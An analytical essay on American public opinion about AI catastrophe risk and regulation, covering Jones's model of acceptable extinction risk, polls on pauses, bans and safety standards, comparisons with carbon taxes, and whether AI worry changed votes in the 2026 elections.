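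The answer depends mainly on how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar shrinks as people get richer. Economists describe this with a utility function, which converts consumption into wellbeing. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Jones also uses functions in which the benefit of extra consumption shrinks faster, at a rate set by a parameter γ (gamma). When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the one before, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

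The table shows the highest risk of extinction that would be worth taking in each case.

| Utility function | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The ceiling explains why even infinite wealth justifies so little risk when γ is 2. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six times a year's consumption, based on the same $10 million figure. Wellbeing is then

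u(c) = 7 − 1/c,

where c is consumption relative to today's. Today c is 1, so wellbeing is 6. With infinite consumption, it would be 7. Gambling a life worth 6 to get one worth 7 makes sense only if the chance of losing is below 1 in 7, or about 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide half of the improvement anyway, once Jones discounts future years, so the highest acceptable risk is half as large, or about 7%.

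Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1.

Longer lives change the result because the ceiling doesn't apply to them. If AI also halved the death rate, life expectancy in the model would rise from 100 to 200 years, and a person with a γ of 2 would accept a 29% risk of extinction instead of 4.9%. From a selfish point of view, dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are equally bad, so a large enough fall in the risk of one can make up for a rise in the risk of the other.

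This is a good reason for pollsters to ask about delayed cures. Someone who believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone could, without contradicting themselves, reject a halt that would deprive them of a cure for heart disease but accept one that would only slow growth. If support for a halt collapsed when a question mentioned cures, that would not show that the worry was shallow, but a collapse at the mention of slightly slower growth would be stronger evidence that it was.

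The model also implies that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, since extra consumption is worth more to them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found a weaker preference for safety among elites, which, if anything, suggests the opposite. Richer people may expect to gain more from AI.

Jones's model compares using AI with never using it, which is a starker choice than voters face. Jones acknowledges that it could be better to wait until safety research has lowered the risk, and most polls ask about this kind of delay. A delay means losing a few years of faster growth or longer lives rather than giving them up forever, so worried people should accept one at much lower levels of risk than the table suggests.

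### What happened to carbon taxes

Voters have been shown a price for climate policy for longer than for AI policy. In American surveys from the late 2010s, about half of respondents were willing to pay a dollar or two a month to fight climate change, but fewer than a third would pay ten dollars. Support fell steeply at sums few households would notice, much as it did in Politico's data-centre question.

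Washington State has voted on carbon pricing several times. In 2016, voters rejected a carbon tax by 59% to 41%, though most of the revenue would have gone to cutting other taxes. In 2018, they rejected a carbon fee that would have funded clean energy and other environmental projects, by 57% to 43%. At least one poll in the month before that vote showed the fee ahead. Oil companies paid for a large campaign against it, and voters heard far more about energy prices than respondents to a short survey do.

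Yet in 2024, Washington voters decided by 62% to 38% to keep a law that makes large polluters buy permits for their emissions, though its opponents blamed it for higher petrol prices. It probably helped that the law was already in force and that most people paid for it indirectly. If AI rules work the same way, voters may defend existing safety rules more readily than they would approve new ones. Gallup's question about maintaining rules would then be a poor guide to support for introducing them.

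The comparison probably makes AI rules look less popular than they would be. Drivers see a carbon tax whenever they buy fuel, but lost economic growth doesn't appear on any bill. Americans are also more divided by party over climate change than over AI safety. But voters had heard arguments about climate change for decades before 2016, and their views had survived some opposition. Support for AI rules has faced much less opposition, and could fall further once a well-funded campaign publicizes what the rules would cost voters.

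Some kinds of AI rules would be easier to attack over their cost than others. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. If companies passed the tax on to their customers, opponents could attack it much as they attacked the carbon fee. They would find it harder to put a price on a law that made a company test a model for three more months before releasing it.

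## How support for a pause depends on the alternative

Support for a policy depends on the alternative as well as on the policy's drawbacks. Most American voters prefer a pause on AI development to leaving AI unregulated, but only about one in five prefer it to mandatory safety standards.

Both results come from the June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute. The institute described three approaches to advanced AI and had voters choose between two at a time:

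- **No regulation.** Users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and the companies that make AI models would face no additional rules.
- **Standards.** Companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including guardrails to stop AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control.
- **A ban.** Building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal until research had shown that they would be safe.

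The ban is temporary, so it amounts to a legally enforced pause. The table gives the percentage of voters who chose each option, and the rest were not sure.

| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78 to 8 | 82 to 7 | 77 to 9 | 74 to 8 |
| Ban or no regulation | 63 to 17 | 73 to 11 | 56 to 24 | 60 to 17 |
| Ban or standards | 21 to 66 | 26 to 64 | 18 to 69 | 19 to 66 |

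Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was standards. All the voters seem to have answered all three questions, so at most a third of those who chose the ban over no regulation also chose it over standards, and the ban was at best a second choice for the rest.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report on the survey, interprets voters' preference for a ban over no regulation as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition. That seems right, but second choices can matter in politics. If Congress blocked standards, or if standards failed, many of these voters might support a ban.

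### What voters read before choosing

In the published wording, none of the three choices above mentions slower innovation, lost growth, falling behind China or any other cost of a ban or of standards. The institute writes that it paired each option with its strongest objection and that its questions named costs such as slower innovation, but this is not true of these three choices. The report lists faster drug discovery among the gains that opponents of regulation fear losing, but voters choosing between a ban and no regulation did not read about it.

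The objections appear in other questions, mostly those about safety tests and government reviews. If voters answered in the published order, they had already read several warnings about slower innovation when they reached the question about the ban. They had also read repeatedly about cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control, so it is unclear whether the earlier questions raised or lowered support for the ban.

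The "no regulation" option was easy to reject because its wording absolved companies and blamed only their customers. Milder alternatives drew more support than that option did. 20% chose "light-touch oversight" over a formal safety review, 22% chose voluntary review over required review, and 24% chose standards led by companies over standards led by the government. Between 62% and 68% still chose the stricter option each time, well below the 78% who chose standards over no regulation.

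The wording also helped standards beat the ban, because it described guardrails that would prevent AI from evading human control and didn't suggest that they might fail. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe and believes that description has little reason to want a ban as well, so the ban's defeat is weak evidence that the fear is shallow. Pollsters could put standards to a harder test by telling a random half of voters that researchers don't yet know how to make such guardrails reliable.

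In the same survey, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, which suggests that many like the idea behind the ban. Since 66% chose standards over the ban, at least 48% of voters must have both agreed with that statement and chosen standards. Some of them may simply have agreed with an appealing statement. Others may have seen a real difference between the statement and the ban, since the ban covered any AI more powerful than today's, and such AI could still be far from smarter than humans. They may also have expected standards to hold companies to the same condition.

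### Rules and local data centres

The institute ran a similar comparison for data centres. When the alternative was a local data centre with no rules specific to AI, 57% preferred a ban on new data centres in their community and 21% preferred the data centre. When the AI in the data centre would be subject to guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38% and support for the data centre rose to 47%.

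This 19-point drop is surprising because the guardrails did not address the most common complaints. They covered AI safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for workers who lose their jobs, but not electricity bills, water or noise. Some voters may oppose data centres partly because they dislike the AI industry, and rules for the industry may reduce that opposition. Others may have read "guardrails" as a promise that somebody would deal with the local problems too.

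The report overstates how willing people are to accept a regulated data centre. Its figures, 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans, come from a third question in which the only alternative was an unregulated data centre. Voters who wanted neither could indicate this only by answering that they were not sure. When voters could refuse a data centre, 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose the regulated one.

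Even those figures may overstate support for a real proposal, because the question did not mention higher energy bills. In the Politico poll that specified a price, higher bills sharply reduced support for a local data centre.

### Seeing the risk and wanting a pause

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a newer Politico poll that asked about both catastrophe and a pause. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September. About two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 48% agreed that development should pause.

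*Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% called the destruction of humanity by AI almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%. The option to pause described AI as already "good enough" and a pause as a way to reduce risks. The other option was to continue development because advanced AI could bring significant benefits.

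| | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| See at least a moderate risk | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Want a pause | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Want development to continue | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Could both see the risk and want a pause | 11% to 48% | 28% to 58% | 4% to 44% |

The last row shows that the totals only loosely limit how many people gave both answers. The smallest possible overlap is the sum of the two shares minus 100%, so for all adults it is 63% + 48% − 100% = 11%. The largest possible overlap is the smaller of the two shares, 48%. Among people who saw the risk, support for a pause could therefore be from about 17% to 76%. The low end would require everyone who did not see the risk to want a pause, which is very unlikely but consistent with the totals.

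In Politico's poll, at least 15% of adults saw a moderate or greater risk but did not choose a pause. They were not necessarily inconsistent, since they may have preferred mandatory standards, which the poll did not offer as an option, or thought that the benefits of AI were worth the risk.

Worry about AI catastrophe probably explains less than half of the gap between Harris and Trump voters in support for a pause. Harris voters were ten points more likely to see the risk and 14 points more likely to want a pause. Even if everyone who saw the risk wanted a pause and nobody else did, the two groups would differ by only ten points on the pause. More realistically, if people who saw the risk were 40 points more likely to want a pause, worry would account for only four of the 14 points. The rest probably reflects other differences between the groups, such as trust in Trump, who has dismissed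 warnings about existential risk.

Politico could settle the question by publishing respondents' answers about a pause, broken down by the level of risk they saw. The Argument published a similar breakdown of its own poll.

The poll also suggests that mentioning the benefits of AI makes a pause less popular. Neither Politico's question nor the AI Policy Institute's offered standards as an option, but Politico's pause beat continuing by 17 points, while the Institute's ban beat no regulation by 46. The Hugging Face hack came between the two polls and should, if anything, have increased support for stopping. Differences in samples and wording could explain part of the gap, but it is large. Among Trump voters, the pause led continuing by only four points.

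### Pause and slowdown questions since 2023

An older survey gives better evidence that worried people want a pause. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults about a pause on some kinds of AI research, which technology leaders had just called for in an open letter. It estimated that 51% of adults supported a pause, 25% opposed it and 20% were neutral.

Support in Rethink Priorities' poll was somewhat lower than in YouGov's 2023 poll, and Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might be the reason. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed, while one of YouGov's versions mentioned more than 1,000 technology leaders. But wording made little difference in YouGov's own test, so differences in the samples and answer options may explain as much of the gap.

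Rethink Priorities also found that support for a pause was higher among people who thought extinction from AI within 50 years more likely, worried more about AI, or expected it to do more harm. The link between expecting extinction and wanting a federal agency to regulate AI was weaker and less reliable. The AIMS survey and the seven-country experiment pointed to the same difference between restrictive policies and regulation in general.

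Still, most supporters of a pause did not expect extinction. Only 22% of adults thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years, so at least 29% of adults supported a pause without holding that view. They may have been worried about something else, or thought that even a small chance of extinction justified a pause.

Support for a pause did not vary clearly with party in 2023. By 2026, Harris voters were 14 points more supportive than Trump voters in the Politico poll, and Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to choose the AI Policy Institute's ban over no regulation. The questions differ, but support for a pause seems to have become more partisan. Support for standards has not yet done so, and the party gap was only five points when the alternative was no regulation.

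Support for a pause is highest when the question presents it as a step towards regulation. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a survey of 1,509 adults in summer 2025, 67% favoured pausing the development of AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", and 16% were opposed. Someone whose first choice was standards could easily agree to a pause on those terms. The question also attributed the idea to experts and gave no argument against it.

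Slowing AI down is more popular than stopping it. When YouGov last asked about the pace of AI, in late July 2026, 63% of Americans said it was advancing too quickly, 24% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow (*Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons*, 2026). Majorities of Democrats (68%), independents (65%) and Republicans (56%) said it was too quick.

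Opinion probably didn't soften between May and July, although the share saying AI was advancing "too fast" was lower in July than the 71% YouGov (2026) reported in May. The May answers add up to 100%, which suggests that YouGov left out people who were unsure, while the July answers add up to only 89%. Among people who gave an opinion in July, 71% said "too fast", the same as in May.

Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, cites an August 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 72% of voters already preferred to slow AI down. But people who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want a halt. In Quinnipiac's September poll, more people chose slowing down than stopping.

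Some polls combine pausing and slowing in one option. *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), from Just Capital, which studies what the public expects of companies, reports that 72% of 1,000 adults surveyed in August supported "pausing or slowing" AI development so that companies could evaluate each model more carefully. Just Capital then calls these people supporters of a pause. But only 30% chose stopping in Quinnipiac's poll, so most of the 72% may have wanted only a slowdown.

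The Just Capital survey shows that some people support a pause or slowdown despite expecting serious drawbacks. Forty percent of adults said that losing American technological or military dominance would be a major problem if AI development paused. Only 28% did not support pausing or slowing, so at least 12% of adults supported it and considered that loss a major problem.

People who used AI every day supported a pause or slowdown more than average (78%) and were also more likely to call each of five possible drawbacks a major problem. They may understand both sides better, but the survey used an opt-in sample, and respondents who tend to agree with everything would produce the same pattern.

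Catastrophe was only one concern among people who supported a pause. When asked what they most wanted companies to address during it, 21% chose data privacy and security, and 20% chose AI safety, including loss of control and harm caused by AI. Another 23% named no specific concern.

### Support after people read the opposing case

In its 2026 surveys in competitive states and congressional districts, the Program for Public Consultation briefly described each proposal and asked people whether they favoured or opposed it. Unlike respondents to its 2025 survey, they did not read arguments first, so the 2026 results can't show how much an opposing argument changes support.

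The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) covers these proposals because they had won bipartisan support in earlier surveys that did include arguments, so high support was to be expected. The table gives the percentage in favour, from 2,509 adults surveyed nationally in February and 600 in Ohio in May and June. About four-fifths of the national sample answered each question.

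| Proposal | National | Republicans | Democrats | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make new AI programs pass a government-designed test | 78% | 78% | 82% | 76% |
| Let the government audit AI programs already in use | 74% | 73% | 77% | 67% |
| Require labels on deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or videos) | 86% | 89% | 88% | 87% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 82% | 85% | 83% | 86% |
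| Create a federal AI agency | 80% | 79% | 85% | 81% |
| Seek a treaty banning autonomous weapons | 79% | 81% | 82% | 79% |

None of these proposals would pause AI development. The tests and audits were for programs that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, and their stated purposes were to enforce regulations, protect data and prevent bias. So the Program for Public Consultation figures show broad support for regulating AI, but they provide little evidence of support for rules to prevent catastrophe.

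In the Program for Public Consultation's 2025 survey, people were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favoured all five domestic proposals. Support for the weapons treaty was 74% in 2025, when people first read arguments for and against it, and 79% in 2026, when they read neither. The arguments may have lowered support by about five points, but concern about AI may also have grown between the surveys, and sampling error could explain most of the gap.

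Before answering several questions in the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters read one sentence from supporters and then one from critics. The table includes four of these questions, along with Politico's question about a pause.

| Policy | Case against it | Support to opposition | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% to 13% | 72% to 14% |
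| Formal safety review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control | 65% to 19% | 66% to 18% |
| Government testing for national security risks | Too much government influence, slower AI development | 59% to 23% | 65% to 18% |
| Shared international safety standards | Foreign influence, slower progress while China continues without restrictions | 55% to 26% | 49% to 33% |
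| A pause (Politico) | Lost benefits of advanced AI | 48% to 31% | 44% to 40% (Trump voters) |

Clear majorities of voters in both parties support required testing and review when they read that these rules could slow innovation. The institute did not ask a comparison group the same questions without the arguments, so any drop in support can't be measured. A real campaign would also present the opposing case at greater length, but support for required tests would still be above half if it fell by 20 points.

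Support for international standards is weaker. A majority still favors them overall, but not quite a majority of Republicans, perhaps because the argument against them involves China.

Support for a pause is the least stable of the support for these policies. A pause won majorities in 2023, even when people read that others disagreed, and a temporary ban was much more popular than no regulation in 2026. But support was just below half when Politico mentioned the benefits of continuing, and 21% when voters could choose mandatory standards instead. Nobody has yet asked voters to choose between a pause and standards after telling them the drawbacks of both.

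## What voters say would change their vote

People can want strict AI rules and still vote for a candidate who opposes them. Pollsters use two kinds of question to study whether AI affects votes. In vote-intention questions, many people say a candidate's position on AI would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. But AI usually comes near the bottom when people rank it alongside prices, health care and other concerns. These rankings are probably the better guide to how many votes AI could change.

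### Questions about AI alone

The most careful vote-intention study comes from the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that has publicly opposed federal preemption, meaning a national law that stops states from regulating AI. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, using a national sample and larger local samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah.

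Respondents imagined learning that a candidate for Congress in their district held one of three positions:

- AI companies should be legally liable for harms to children.
- The law should limit states' power to regulate AI.
- Power generation for AI data centres should get permits faster.

Respondents then said whether the candidate's position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Toscano and Stone randomly varied the position and the candidate's party, and each person saw only one combination. Each position's score was the share of people who were more likely to vote for the candidate minus the share who were less likely.

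Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties with both Trump and Harris voters. Democrats strongly opposed candidates who supported preemption or faster permits, while Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about both. But Republican candidates who supported preemption did very badly in the 17 states where Trump's vote share was highest, even among Republicans. In the most Democratic states, Republicans favoured such candidates.

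That last contrast is uncertain because it depends on small groups. Three positions, two candidate parties, two kinds of voter and three groups of states make 36 combinations, with an average of about 170 respondents in each. The margin of error on a score from a group that size is about 11 points. It is probably larger in the Democratic states, because five of the six local samples came from Republican states.

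Toscano and Stone call their results "genuine causal estimates", but also advise readers to treat what people report about changing their vote with caution. Because the researchers assigned positions at random, they can tell that a position changes what people say about a candidate. They can't tell whether it would change a vote, because they didn't describe an opponent. Republican voters who say they are less likely to vote for a Republican candidate who supports preemption may still prefer that candidate to any Democrat.

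None of the three positions was about catastrophe. Elsewhere in the survey, 69% of voters wanted major fines or penalties for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% wanted them if an AI gave instructions to a terrorist. But voters were not asked whether they would vote for a candidate who supported such penalties.

The AI Policy Institute's older poll of 1,021 voters came closer to asking about the danger of AI in general. Voters chose between a candidate who supported regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large" and one who favoured a hands-off policy "because the potential economic benefits are so significant". About three-quarters of voters, and 71% of Republicans, preferred the first candidate. The poll also found that 73% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue for them as it developed. The institute gives the date only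 as 15 January, but it calls Biden and Trump the likely nominees, so the year was probably 2024.

Some polls from shortly before the 2026 election appear to link AI to voting more directly than they do. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, which defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Of the respondents, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. These are views about a technology and a policy rather than about candidates.

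Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released five weeks before the election, reports that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. In the same poll, 51% wanted Democrats to win the House and 39% wanted Republicans to win it. At least 10% must therefore have wanted both stricter guardrails and a Republican House. If their local Republican opposed guardrails, these voters would have to choose between the two, and a question about AI alone can't show which they would choose.

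AI looks even more important when polls ask whether candidates should have a plan for it. Harbath reports in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters called it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But voters can want a plan without giving anything up, and people who disagree completely about AI can all want one. The question also combined regulation with jobs, so the result is weak evidence about fear of catastrophe.

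### Why these questions overstate the effect

For many policies, not just AI rules, a large share of voters say a candidate's position would affect their vote. *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters for the news outlet Puck, includes questions about 15 policies on other subjects. In it, 61% said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported higher taxes on high earners, and 50% said the same about a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay. For each of the 15 policies, at most 29% said the candidate's position would make no difference.

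Yet 70% of the same voters said they would definitely vote for the Republican or definitely for the Democrat if the congressional election were held that day. On Medicare for All, a proposal for government health insurance, 57% said a candidate's support would make them more likely to vote for that candidate and 26% said less likely, a total of 83%. So at least 53% of voters (83% + 70% − 100%) said both that the policy would affect their vote and that they had definitely decided which party to vote for. Most of them probably said "more likely" to mean that they liked the policy and "less likely" to mean that they didn't.

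The questions also tell people a candidate's view on AI just before they answer, and little else about the candidate. The AI Policy Institute left out the candidates' parties. Toscano and Stone included the party, which makes their test harder, but left out the candidate's views on other issues. Candidate-choice experiments such as Alvarez and Morrier's measure an issue's importance better.

Vote-intention questions can still show which positions are safe to take. Puck's respondents did reject some positions, such as abolishing police and prisons. Only 10% said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who wanted to do this, and 73% said they would be less likely. Similarly, Toscano and Stone's results are good evidence that a candidate is better off campaigning for liability than for preemption, though they don't reliably show how many votes the choice would be worth.

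### How AI ranks against other issues

Very few people choose AI when asked to pick the single biggest issue facing the country. In Puck's survey, 2% picked it from a list of 16 issues. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports 1% for the same question a month earlier. In both surveys, 4% chose AI as their first or second issue, compared with about 45% who chose the cost of living.

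Few people bring up AI unprompted. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a July Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 adults. Half of them wrote down the one issue they most wanted local candidates for Congress to talk about, and only 2% of that half named AI or technology. The other half chose from a list that did not include AI.

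A much larger share chose AI in an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% counted it among the most important issues for their vote.

| Survey | What people did | AI | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June | Chose the biggest issue from a list | 1% | Cost of living, 29% |
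| Puck, July | Chose the biggest issue from a list | 2% | Cost of living, 29% |
| Pew Research Center, July | Wrote down one issue for candidates to discuss | 2% (including technology) | Economic issues, 27% |
| AP-NORC, October | Could count several issues as most important | 35% | The economy, 85% |

The 35% is so much higher mainly because people could give several answers. Besides the economy and AI, 84% counted the cost of living among the most important issues, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. These five figures add up to 337%, so people counted more than three issues on average. Someone can sincerely include AI and still vote on the economy.

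In the Pew survey, 49% of adults were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, not far below the 54% who were very concerned about electricity prices. But hardly any wanted candidates to talk about AI more than any other issue.

The June and July surveys took place before the full extent of the Hugging Face hack became known. That news might have made AI a higher priority, but if so, the increase was small. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whose unsuccessful run for Congress the AI industry had opposed. The organisation would presumably have liked AI to rank higher, which makes the result more credible.

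Voters named the same top issues in other surveys from the end of the campaign. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the Iran war as voters' top priorities. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

None of these surveys listed catastrophe separately from AI in general. A respondent who chose "artificial intelligence" may have been thinking of jobs, chatbots for children or a nearby data centre. In Jain's poll for The Argument, only about a third of the voters who put AI in their top two issues thought extinction was likely. If the same was true of Puck's respondents, just over 1% of likely voters both put AI in their top two and thought extinction was likely. The share who prioritise AI catastrophe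 could be somewhat higher, because a person who fears it might choose "national security" instead.

Gallup asked separately about one AI issue, data-centre construction. EconoTimes reports that 30% of registered voters called it extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. A pollster could just as easily ask about the risk of losing control of AI.

People who work in politics also expect AI to matter little. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% picked AI or data centres, while 93% picked inflation and the cost of living. Such expectations can be self-fulfilling, because a candidate whose staff think AI won't affect votes has little reason to take a clear position on it, and without clear positions voters can't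 choose between candidates on the issue.

### Which party voters trust on AI

Voters who don't know their local candidates' positions on AI may judge by party instead. Polls in September 2026 gave conflicting results on which party voters trusted more on the issue.

*Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, Axios, 2026) reports that Republicans led Democrats on AI by 42% to 40% in a New York Times/Siena poll released on 15 September. The lead was within the margin of error, but AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans were ahead. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters. Quinnipiac University then found Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%.

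Differences between the samples probably don't explain the 15-point gap between the two polls on AI. If Quinnipiac had interviewed more Democrats, the party would have done better in its poll on every issue. But the polls were no more than 5 points apart on three other issues. The Democratic lead was 7 points in the Times/Siena poll and 6 in Quinnipiac's on the economy, 7 and 3 on immigration, and 8 and 13 on the cost of living.

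Some voters may have turned to the Democrats during those two weeks because Trump had just attacked people who warn of an AI catastrophe. Or many voters may have had no settled view and answered differently depending on the wording. Either way, trust in the parties seems much less stable on AI than on older issues.

Earlier polls support the second explanation. *Party Handling of Issues*, a YouGov poll from late 2025, let people answer "both about the same" or "not sure". The Washington Times (2026) describes an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from February and March 2026, and The Greek Courier (2026), a blog, reprints that poll's figures on the parties. The table compares these two polls with later ones. The last column shows the percentage who did not choose a party.

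| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, same or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, late 2025 | 18% | 20% | 62% |
| NBC News, February–March 2026 | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| Fox News, April 2026 | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | 21% | 24% | 55% |
| Times/Siena, September 2026 | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 42% | 29% | 29% |

The share of people who chose a party ranged from 38% to 97%. Opinion can't have swung back and forth that much within a year, so the answer options must explain most of the variation. When people could easily say that they preferred neither party, more than half did. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only if respondents volunteered it, and 13% did. Many people who choose a party when pressed are probably naming the one they usually vote for.

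In Pew's survey, 51% of respondents said they agreed with neither party on AI policy, compared with 24% to 33% on crime, abortion, the environment, military force, the budget deficit and policies about gay and transgender people. In Puck's survey, 22% of voters had no opinion of how Trump was handling AI, compared with 3% for the economy, immigration and foreign policy.

This uncertainty is reasonable, because a voter who wants mandatory safety standards could not be confident of getting them from either party. According to Rothschild, Trump is pushing to expand AI as fast as possible, other Republicans take more nuanced positions, and Democrats treat AI as urgent but don't agree on what to do.

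Party loyalty also makes worry about AI less likely to change votes. In the Pew survey, only 3% of Republicans and Republican-leaning voters planned to vote for a Democrat for Congress, and 2% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning voters planned to vote for a Republican. A worried Democrat who trusts Democrats more on AI would vote for a Democrat even without the worry.

### How 700 worried voters become two changed votes

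A rough calculation, not meant as a forecast, illustrates how worry can be widespread and still have almost no effect on an election. It uses survey figures where they exist, but these come from different samples, and the last step is a guess.

Imagine 1,000 voters, of whom 700 are worried that AI could threaten human survival. That is slightly below the 73% of adults in the September Quinnipiac University Poll. For worry about AI to change someone's vote, suppose that the person must rank AI first, see a difference between the candidates on it, and otherwise have voted for the other candidate. Then

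changed votes = worried voters × share who rank AI first × share of those who see a difference × share of those who would otherwise have voted the other way.

In Puck's survey, 2% of voters ranked AI first, which is 20 of the 1,000. Assume that all 20 are among the worried, so that they make up 2.9% of the 700. In Pew's survey, 45% of adults agreed with one of the parties on AI policy. If the same share of the 20 see a difference between their candidates, nine are left. Finally, assume that one in five of these nine would otherwise have voted for the other candidate. The result is

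700 × 2.9% × 45% × 20% ≈ 1.8,

or about two changed votes.

One in five is probably too high, given how few people in Pew's survey planned to vote for the other party. The 45% may be too low, because people who rank AI first probably pay more attention to what candidates say about it. The next table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Voters who give AI enough priority | Who see a difference | Who would have voted the other way | Changed votes per 1,000 |
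|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 45% | 20% | 2 |
| Only those who also think extinction likely (a third) | 7 | 45% | 20% | Fewer than 1 |
| Everyone who ranks AI first sees a difference | 20 | 100% | 20% | 4 |
| Ranking AI second is enough | 40 | 45% | 20% | 4 |
| Everyone sees a difference, and half would have voted the other way | 20 | 100% | 50% | 10 |
| Counting AI among several important issues is enough | 350 | 45% | 20% | 32 |

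The result stays below ten unless the assumptions are extreme or AI can change the votes of people who don't rank it near the top. The last row uses the 35% from the AP-NORC survey and assumes that AI outweighs everything else those people care about, which it usually wouldn't. But AI could sometimes decide the vote of someone who finds the candidates about equally good on other issues. The starting case leaves out such voters because it counts only people who rank AI first, so it may be somewhat too low.

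Two changed votes in 1,000 could still decide a very close race. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so two switches in the same direction change the margin by four votes, or 0.4 percentage points. The effect would be smaller if worried voters disagreed about which candidate was better on AI, since their switches would partly cancel out.

A small effect on votes is weak evidence that the worry is shallow, because the calculation has the same result whether the worry is shallow or a considered judgement.

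The effect could also grow quickly, because the three shares are multiplied together. If a campaign about AI safety doubled all three, 40 voters would rank AI first, 90% of them would see a difference, and 40% of those would otherwise have voted the other way. About 14 votes would change instead of two, even with the same number of worried voters.

AI could affect primaries more than general elections, because primary voters choose between candidates of the same party. A Republican voter who dislikes preemption can vote against a Republican candidate who supports it without helping a Democrat. Toscano and Stone suggest that the risk to these candidates may be greatest in strongly Republican states, where Republican voters objected to preemption most.

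## What voters did in 2026

In 2026, campaign groups with opposing views on AI regulation spent tens of millions of dollars on American elections for the first time. There is little sign in the results that fear of an AI catastrophe changed how people voted. But few voters chose between candidates who clearly disagreed about the danger, so the elections were a weak test of whether that fear can change votes. The clearest votes on AI-related issues were local ones about data centres, and most people seem to have based those votes on household bills, water and land.

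### A primary about AI

On 23 June, Democrats in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, chose a candidate to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler. One contender, the state Assembly member Alex Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Bores campaigned mainly on AI regulation. According to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026), the platform included a tax on companies' use of AI, protections for children, and rules requiring large AI companies to disclose how they test for safety.

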